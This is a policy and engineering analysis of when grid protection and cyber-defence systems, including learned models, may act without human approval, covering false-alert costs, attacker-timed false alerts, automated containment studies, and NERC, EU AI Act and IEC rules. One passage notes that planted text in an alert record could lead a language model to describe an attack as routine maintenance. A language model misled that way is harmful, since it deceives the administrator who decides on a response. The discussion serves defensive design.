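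Suppose a system raises 100 alerts a year, of which 20 are real. A needless action does harm C, and a missed threat does 10C. If nobody could respond in time, acting automatically on every alert would do 80C of harm a year, while ignoring them all would do 200C. Now suppose an attacker adds 20 false alerts, timed for the coldest evenings, when a shutdown does 20 times the usual harm. Automatic action would then do 480C of harm, more than twice as much as ignoring the alerts.

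Six well-timed false alerts are enough to cancel the whole benefit of acting automatically (6 × 20C = 120C). A designer may find that number more useful than a guess at how often attacks will happen. If an attacker could easily produce six such alerts, the automatic action is a liability even though it has worked well for years.

Attackers also make the base rate depend on the rule. If the equipment stopped acting automatically, attackers would gain much less from false alerts and would probably cause fewer of them. A year of data collected while a model only gave advice may therefore contain no deliberate false alerts, and such alerts could begin once the model is allowed to act.

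Attackers also make test results a less reliable guide to how a model will perform. Even if a model has caught 30,000 ordinary faults in a row, an attacker looks for the cases it gets wrong and may use the same one every time.

The risk of attack doesn't justify removing automatic trips from power-line relays, which have a long record of acting mostly on real faults. It is a stronger argument against a new scheme that acts on data from many distant sites, where one false message could trip a lot of equipment.

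### Isolating computers at the speed of an attack

Cyber defence also has short-window alerts. When software detects an intruder, it can cancel a stolen login, isolate a computer or cut a network link before anyone has looked at the alert.

Attackers became faster in 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports on tools that plan an intrusion, run each step and choose the next, often against many targets at once. In several attacks, a group using one of these tools, ARTEX, gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. People still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

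Three hours is much longer than the 10 to 30 minutes that industrial rules usually require for a human response. But the three hours start when the attack does, and the first convincing alert may come late. If it comes after two hours and 50 minutes, the defender has 10 minutes left. Defenders also have to notice that alert among many others. Wei and colleagues report that security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and 20,000 a day is one every 4.3 seconds.

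US agencies gave slightly different advice within a week of each other. The FBI wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) asks organisations to name people authorised to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". CISA also says the new tools bring speed and scale but no new techniques or targets, so ordinary measures that don't depend on a quick reaction, such as separating networks, still help.

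Whether to automate containment should depend on what the step does when the alert is false.

| Containment step | Likely effect of a false alert |
|---|---|
| Cancel one user's login | The user signs in again |
| Block an outside address | Other people who share that address lose access |
| Disconnect the office network from the plant | Reports and remote support stop, but the plant can usually keep running |
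| Isolate a control-room computer | Operators may lose alarms or the ability to send commands |
| Cut the link between two protection relays | A fault may last longer, or a healthy line may trip |

The first step is an easy case for automation, but the last two can recreate failures that have contributed to power outages. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarm system had stopped working. Isolating the wrong computer could leave operators just as unaware of problems on the grid. They should at least get an immediate message listing the screens they can no longer trust.

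The FBI published 102 IP addresses linked to the attacks but warned that cloud providers reassign them, so a defender should check each one against current data before blocking it.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses very little when an attempt fails, while a defender who isolates the wrong machine may stop a factory.

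### What studies of automated defence measured

Zhang and colleagues designed a system to avoid such overreactions. One learned policy proposes a response, and a more cautious one challenges it. A causal model learned from past data limits which steps can follow which, so the system has to gather evidence before it isolates anything. If the two policies disagree strongly, or the evidence is weak, a person decides.

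The system caught 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three other detectors. It wrongly flagged 21.2% of harmless cases without the cautious policy and 59.4% without the cause-and-effect model.

The test used CICIoT2023, a public set of laboratory recordings of internet-connected devices. The recordings were made before the defence existed, so the attackers in them could not adapt to it. Zhang and colleagues do not claim the system is ready for use, and they call for tests on live traffic.

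The mix of test cases is a bigger problem for using the 1.8% figure. The published results imply that about 85% of the cases were attacks. If 1 case in 10,000 were an attack, the same system would raise about 187 false alerts for every attack it caught, and p would be about 0.5%. It might be acceptable to cancel 187 logins needlessly to stop one serious intrusion, but not to isolate 187 control-room computers.

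Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much an attacker can raise the false-positive rate. If manipulation changes the statistical distribution of harmless data by a distance d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate rises by at most d. An attacker who can alter only 5% of harmless records could therefore raise it from 1.8% to no more than 6.8%. But slight changes to every record could bring d close to 1, and the limit would then allow almost any false-positive rate.

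*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more conservative system for schools and universities. Fixed rules determine how serious an alert is and which response applies. A language model explains the alert but cannot change the decision or access the firewall. The system can contain high-risk threats automatically but needs human approval for medium-risk ones. It also checks a list of protected addresses twice, limits how long each block lasts and can reverse blocks.

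In tests with simulated alerts, the rules produced the intended response in all 30 borderline cases, and the system processed 100 events without creating an unintended firewall rule. Processing took about 33 seconds per alert. The study began after the alert had been raised, so it did not measure false positives. It shows that the system follows its rules, but not that the alerts warrant a response.

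Wei and colleagues' agents worked with records of real investigations on company networks, where the alerts concerned events such as unusual logins and file access. The agents had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent using the same tools, but they took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with the single agent's 45. Wei and colleagues say they calculated the false-positive rate on alerts that the system judged harmless. This is not the usual definition, so the rate isn't comparable with Zhang's 1.8%. None of the three studies tested what happens when a defence isolates working industrial equipment.

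### People can be deceived and overloaded too

Attackers can also deceive a human approver, because a false reading that would make a relay respond wrongly can also appear on the operator's screen. Triton was allegedly meant to make an unsafe plant look normal, and an operator who saw only normal readings would have had no reason to shut it down.

An attacker can also bury a real alert among false ones. Suppose an analyst needs 3 minutes per alert, and an attacker sets off 200 false alerts at the start of a three-hour intrusion. The analyst can check 60 of the 201 alerts before the intrusion ends. If nothing distinguishes the real one, the analyst has about a 30% chance of reaching it.

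Even a system like Huynh and colleagues' could let planted text influence the decision indirectly. The language model cannot approve a response, but its explanation goes to the administrator who can. If the planted text led the model to describe an attack as routine maintenance, the administrator might not approve a response. Showing the original record beside the explanation would help, if the administrator has time to read it.

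A person is much harder to deceive when they can check something outside the attacker's reach, for example by phoning someone who can see the equipment. Such a check takes minutes, so it suits slow threats and irreversible actions. Consistent with this, the FBI recommends human sign-off for payments, which may be unrecoverable once sent to a criminal, but automatic containment for intrusions, where a cancelled login is easy to restore.

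### Limiting what a false alert can do

Independent measurements help only if the attacker can't reach them all in the same way. A single intruder may compromise three sensors on one network. A second sensor is more useful if it has different wiring and, ideally, measures a different physical quantity. For example, if the first measures a line's current, the second could measure its temperature.

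The FBI recommends keeping safety controllers on an isolated network with a one-way gateway, which lets data out but no commands in. It also recommends an alarm on the operator's screen whenever a controller's physical key is in the programming position.

Physical plausibility checks can expose a false reading without a second sensor of the same kind. Suppose three lines bring 300, 200 and 100 megawatts into a substation, which delivers 595 and loses 5 as heat. If a false reading raises the first line to 700, 400 megawatts are unaccounted for. Software can detect this mismatch immediately, although it may not be able to identify which reading is wrong. An attacker could avoid detection by falsifying several readings consistently, but this is harder. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect their cause-and-effect check to filter out only unsophisticated manipulation.

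The designer also has to choose what happens when a check fails. If a failed check blocks the automatic action, an attacker can prevent a needed trip by making the readings disagree. If a failed check causes a trip, the attacker can shut the equipment down the same way. Falling back to a local relay with its own wiring avoids both problems, provided the relay can detect the threat.

A limit on how much a scheme can disconnect at once reduces harm even when the attacker has fooled every sensor. In the earlier example of 100 devices that share warning software, the rare false alarms that tripped all of them raised the threshold for automatic action from 9% to about 80%. If the scheme could trip only five devices before a person had to approve more, and five trips did 5C of harm, the threshold would fall back to about 10%. A deliberate false alert would then do 5C of harm instead of 2,000C.

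The limit needs to cover a period of time, or the attacker can repeat the false alert. It also has to cover the whole grid, because 20 companies that each allow five trips allow 100 between them. It should not be a setting in software that the attacker may have changed. Connecting only five devices to the scheme is cruder but much harder to defeat.

Limiting how much load an automatic scheme can disconnect can do harm in a real emergency. When a grid suddenly loses a lot of generation, automatic load shedding may have to disconnect thousands of megawatts within seconds, and stopping after a few hundred could cause the collapse that load shedding is meant to prevent. It therefore makes more sense to limit schemes that act on remote data or a learned model, but not relays that measure frequency or faults locally.

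Manual recovery reduces the harm from false alerts that still trigger automatic action. If the harm is proportional to the length of an outage, restoring power in 2 hours instead of 8 cuts C by three-quarters. With L unchanged at ten times the original C, the threshold for automatic action when nobody can respond in time falls from 9% to about 2%. The attacker also gains less from each false alert.

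As with ordinary misoperations, restoring equipment quickly is risky if nobody knows why it tripped, because the same false reading may trip it again. Crews need a way to inspect the equipment, disconnect the suspect data source and run temporarily on simpler local protection. The FBI recommends that plant owners practise their contingency plans. They should do some of this practice with the usual control-room computers switched off, since an attack may make those computers unavailable or untrustworthy.

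## What current rules require of automated control

The FBI's advice on attacks is voluntary, but other rules on automatic control are legally binding. Some are laws, such as EU regulations, and others are technical standards that a law makes mandatory, such as the main US grid rules. Companies also follow voluntary guidance and industry standards, often because a regulator, customer or insurer expects them to.

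Grid rules require equipment to act without human approval in some emergencies. Newer AI rules put more weight on human oversight, but they don't generally require a person to approve every action.

### Load shedding that nobody approves

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC to write mandatory reliability standards. A proposed standard takes effect only after FERC approves it, as FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* explains.

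NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, standard PRC-006-5, contains the clearest requirement for automatic action. Companies must install relays that automatically disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. A regional planning coordinator designs the programme in advance.

The programme has to work in simulations where part of the grid has separated from the rest and lacks up to 25% of the generation it needs. Suppose such an island has 10,000 megawatts of demand, 7,500 of generation and 40,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines. By the formula given earlier, its frequency initially falls by about 1.9 hertz per second. At that rate, it drops from 60 to 59.5 hertz in about 0.27 seconds and passes 58 in just over a second, which is too fast for an operator to approve any action.

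In the simulations, the frequency must stay above a set curve for 60 seconds or settle between 59.3 and 60.7 hertz. It must also stay below an upper curve, because disconnecting too many customers pushes the frequency too high. Voltage also has limits, because high voltage at low frequency can overheat transformers.

Load shedding raised the voltage during the Iberian blackout. NERC's standard requires transmission owners to control such overvoltage by automatically switching reactors, capacitors and lines if the load-shedding programme calls for it. This would have solved only part of the problem in Spain, where the voltage was climbing before any load shedding began.

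People use their judgment before and after the event. Planning coordinators must test the programme by simulation at least every five years, and must include generators that would trip unusually early. If part of the grid separates and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, they have a year to assess how the equipment and the programme performed. The grid is quickly adding solar plants and data centres, so a careful planner would probably test more often than every five years.

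The EU has a similar requirement in its 2017 network code on electricity emergency and restoration, Regulation (EU) 2017/2196. In continental Europe, automatic disconnection starts with 5% of national demand when grid frequency falls to 49 hertz and must reach about 45% by 48 hertz. Grid operators also have a procedure for disconnecting customers manually in slower emergencies.

The code also provides for automatic schemes against voltage collapse, such as disconnecting customers when voltage is low or blocking transformer tap changers. Both measures address falling voltage, so they would have been little use against the high voltage that brought down the Spanish grid.

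### Reviewing a scheme before and after it acts

Remedial action schemes can also disconnect generators or customers without approval, but people have to review the design first. According to FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), NERC's standard PRC-012-2 is meant to ensure that these schemes don't create unintended or unacceptable risks to the grid. FERC approved the standard in *Order No. 837* (2017).

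According to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC had ruled some of the original standards unenforceable, calling them "fill in the blank" standards and objecting to the role they gave regional bodies.

Under the current standard, a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across several companies, reviews a scheme before it enters service. Planners then re-evaluate it at least every five years. Under one test in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the grid must meet the same performance requirements even if a single component fails when the scheme needs to operate.

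Suppose the scheme in the earlier example of two power lines to a city relied on a single sensor. If that sensor failed when one line tripped, the other line would carry 2,000 megawatts, above its limit of 1,500. The owner would need a second sensor or some other way to relieve the line. NERC exempts only "limited impact" schemes, meaning those that could not contribute to cascading trips, voltage collapse or similar instability by operating wrongly or failing to operate.

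The single-failure test is a poor fit for learned models because a model can give a wrong answer about an event while every component works as designed, and a second copy would make the same mistake. A reviewer could, and probably should, treat a wrong answer as a component failure, but NERC seems to have written the test with broken equipment in mind.

NERC's misoperation standard, PRC-004, applies after a protection system has acted. The owner generally has 120 days to work out whether the system misoperated. Once the owner finds a cause, it has 60 days to plan a correction or explain why it won't make one.

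Whether a learned model's mistakes would be reported depends on what the model measures. Texas RE's definition of a protection system for misoperation reports includes relays that respond to electrical quantities. A model inside a relay that acts on current and voltage would seem to qualify, but one that disconnects a line because a camera shows smoke might not, so its wrong trips could go unreported. Regulators can extend the definition, as Texas already does to include relays that respond to pressure inside transformers.

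### Authority for operators

NERC's TOP-001 and IRO-001 standards require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to keep their areas reliable by acting themselves or instructing others. A company that receives an instruction must comply unless compliance is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. In an emergency, an operator can therefore order another company to disconnect customers without negotiating first.

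These standards rely on people for problems that develop over minutes. When power flows exceed a limit that protects the wider grid from instability or cascading trips, operators must bring them back within a set time of at most 30 minutes. That time is in line with the longer industrial minimums for a human response, but it doesn't help operators if an automatic scheme acts first, as one did in San Diego in 2011 without the grid operator knowing it existed.

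NERC later proposed requiring companies to train the relevant staff on protection systems and remedial action schemes, and FERC approved the requirement. Another standard, PER-005, requires the organisations that run the grid to list the real-time tasks that affect its reliability and train their staff to perform them. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator might never perform them in a career.

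None of these NERC standards has special requirements for learned models. In July 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) reported that NERC's protection engineers had set up a small group to write a short paper on AI in protection systems. Their discussions covered an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. A wrong setting from the tool could trip equipment years later, even with no model running at the time.

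Binding requirements could take much longer to write than a short paper. A draft revision of NERC's standard on coordinating generator controls and protection won 39% approval in its first vote and 44% in its second, in 2023. NERC then postponed the work, and Ndusorouwa had no progress to report in 2026.

### When the EU AI Act treats a model as high-risk

The EU's AI Act does address learned models. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* summarises its detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management, data, documentation and record keeping. High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* explains that these uses are high-risk because a failure could endanger people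 on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

An ordinary relay falls outside the Act because people write the rule it applies. The Act's requirements could therefore apply to a trip caused by a learned model but not to the same trip caused by a fixed current limit.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

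The provider determines a system's intended purpose, so a company might be tempted to describe a model that controls the load on power lines as an efficiency tool. The rule about failures limits this, because the description shouldn't matter if a wrong command could make a line overheat and sag onto a road.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of how the Commission would classify particular systems.

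| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports decisions about critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of an approaching outage, as one precaution among several | No | It isn't essential and doesn't act by itself |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm |
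| Watches grid communication networks for intruders | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Recognises heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | A missed object could lead to a collapse |

The first two systems in the table are hard to tell apart, since both detect something unusual and leave the decision to an operator. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as excluding systems that only inform people, but the first system does only that.

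The Commission reasons that a false outage warning would not cause an outage. This leaves out missed events, such as those that FirstEnergy's alarm screen failed to show in 2003. The Commission counts missed events in the bridge example, so counting them for the grid as well would be more consistent.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect a system's classification under the draft guidelines, so a company can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding an approval button. This seems to conflict with the outage example, where the system gets a lower classification partly because it leaves the action to an operator.

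The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Whether oversight means approval

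The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's requirements for human oversight as amended in July 2026. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
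- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action in advance. Article 14 does require at least two people to verify results from certain biometric identification systems before any action is taken on them. That extra requirement would make little sense if every high-risk system already needed approval before acting. Article 14 also matches the oversight measures to a system's "level of autonomy", so it evidently allows for some systems that act by themselves.

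Someone could still argue for a stricter reading, under which nobody can "effectively" oversee an action that is over before they see it. That reading would more or less ban learned models from fast protection, and the word "effectively" is weak support for so broad a ban. The courts may have to settle the question.

Suppose a learned model disconnects customers 0.3 seconds after a loss of generation. No operator could override that trip in time, but engineers can limit how much load the model controls, and operators can monitor it, switch it off beforehand, and reconnect customers afterwards. This oversight of the system as a whole seems to fit Article 14 if the harm from one wrong trip is small. That reading is much less convincing if the model could black out a region in its first second of operation.

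On a grid, a stop button that halts a model in a safe state should usually hand control to a conventional relay, because leaving the equipment unprotected is dangerous and disconnecting it may be too.

A stop button can also do harm if an operator misreads the situation and switches off protection that is working correctly. Britain's nuclear regulator wants designs that prevent this. A utility could meet both aims by letting operators switch the model off at any time except during the second or so when it is responding to an event. The words "appropriate and proportionate" probably allow that.

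### The dates changed in 2026

Article 14 does not yet apply to AI in infrastructure. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and national arrangements.

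Systems in service before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company that installs a model in mid-2027 could run it for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant design change. If it doesn't, the exempt model could eventually behave quite differently from the one the company installed.

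The amendments also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write corresponding requirements for AI into the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A learned emergency stop on a factory machine would then fall under those rules, while the AI Act would cover a learned trip on a power line.

### The December 2025 guidance

In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners advise plant and grid owners to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They cite safety concerns and delay.

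Safety is a reasonable ground for caution, but latency is a strange reason to add a person, because sending an AI system's output to an operator slows the response further. The system may already be too slow for industrial control, especially if it runs on a distant cloud server. If the window is a few seconds, faster equipment on site is a better remedy.

"Limit" is also weaker than "prohibit". The agencies' list of uses includes small pre-trained models in local controllers, for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a safe state. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest adding points where a person can intervene, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They are much firmer about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

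The agencies ask owners to understand when an AI system gives wrong results, and to compare its false positives with the base rate of true ones. This comparison is useful because it would expose a system like the earlier once-a-minute detector, whose alerts were nearly all false. The agencies do not set an acceptable ratio, which would have to depend on how much harm an action triggered by a false alert could cause.

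Their worked example is an AI system that should predict an industrial generator's failures 30 days ahead. They include no comparable example for an alert that leaves 30 seconds to respond, when an owner would most need help.

Some of the security advice also affects where a fast model can run. The agencies prefer to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. This makes intrusion harder, but it also prevents a model outside the network from commanding a breaker. A model that must act within milliseconds therefore has to run inside the control network, close to the equipment.

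The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for falling back from AI to non-AI systems.

### Functional-safety standards

A learned model that shuts down a chemical plant by itself would normally have to meet functional-safety standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Neither is itself a law, but regulators often treat both as good practice.

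IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For safeguards that operate only occasionally, each level has a range for the probability of failure on demand. The last column below uses the earlier rule of thumb to estimate how many real demands a model must handle without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its probability of failure is within the level's upper limit.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Demands without a failure |
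|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

A real project would need more demands, because the limit covers the whole safeguard. If a sensor, a model and a valve are each allotted a third of the level 2 limit, the model has to handle about 900 demands instead of 300.

Test results alone would not be enough. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate with probabilities, from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes and recur under the same conditions. Software failures are systematic, so engineers have to control them during development by writing down what the program must do, tracing the code back to those requirements and checking each part. This is very hard with a learned model, because nobody wrote a requirement for each of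 its weights.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists fault correction by AI as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. This entry does not cover learned models that only detect faults, and a company can still use a technique that is not recommended if it documents its reasons.

IEC 61511 allows a company to put a safeguard in the plant's ordinary control system, separate from the safety system, and claim that it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. A learned model might qualify if it were independent of the original failure and a conventional shutdown system backed it up. Engineers could then credit it with at most the risk reduction they usually assign to an operator who responds to an alarm.

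ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives more specific advice on AI. It says that engineers can assess some AI with existing functional-safety methods, that other AI needs additional evidence, and that no known methods are sufficient for the rest. It also discusses using a conventional safety function to supervise an AI system. The report contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification, TS 22440. For now, CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

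### Conflicts and gaps

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Action without prior human approval | Specific to learned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC load-shedding standard | Mandatory standard | Required | No |
| NERC remedial action scheme standard | Mandatory standard | Permitted after review | No |
| NERC misoperation standard | Mandatory standard | Permitted, with investigation afterwards | No |
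| NERC operator-authority standards | Mandatory standards | Permitted; operators can also act or give orders | No |
| EU emergency grid code | Binding law | Required | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies to infrastructure only from 2 December 2027 | Permitted if people can oversee, override and stop the system | Covers AI, including learned models |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary | Limited, for AI | Yes |
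| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them | Permitted if the safeguard meets its integrity level | Barely |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Voluntary advice | Depends on the technology and its use | Covers AI, including learned models |

The sharpest conflict would arise if a US utility replaced its underfrequency relays with a learned model. Requiring human approval, as CISA advises, would break NERC's requirement for automatic tripping. The NERC standard would prevail because it is mandatory. The utility could avoid the conflict by keeping the relays and using the model only to advise planners on settings, which they would have days to check.

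A European grid company could face a similar tension from December 2027. The grid code requires automatic load shedding, and Article 14 would require people to be able to override any high-risk AI that carried it out. The company could comply with both if operators can return control to ordinary relays, but not if they can switch off load shedding altogether.

None of these rules specifies how low a learned model's error rate must be before the model can act within milliseconds. NERC's load-shedding simulations come closest to a performance test, but a model trained on similar simulations could pass and still fail on the real grid.

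The rules also barely cover customers' own equipment. The data centres that dropped off the US grid in July 2026 used their own protection equipment to disconnect, but the NERC standards described here apply to companies that own, plan or run the grid. Ndusorouwa reports that NERC's protection engineers were still assessing the risks from such large customers that month.

The rules also don't ensure that anyone will count a learned model's ordinary mistakes. The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, but a needless trip that cuts power to one street for ten minutes would probably not qualify. Engineers need counts of these small errors to estimate how often a model's alerts are right. NERC is considering a new template for misoperation reports in early 2028, which would be a good opportunity to add a field for whether a learned model made the decision.
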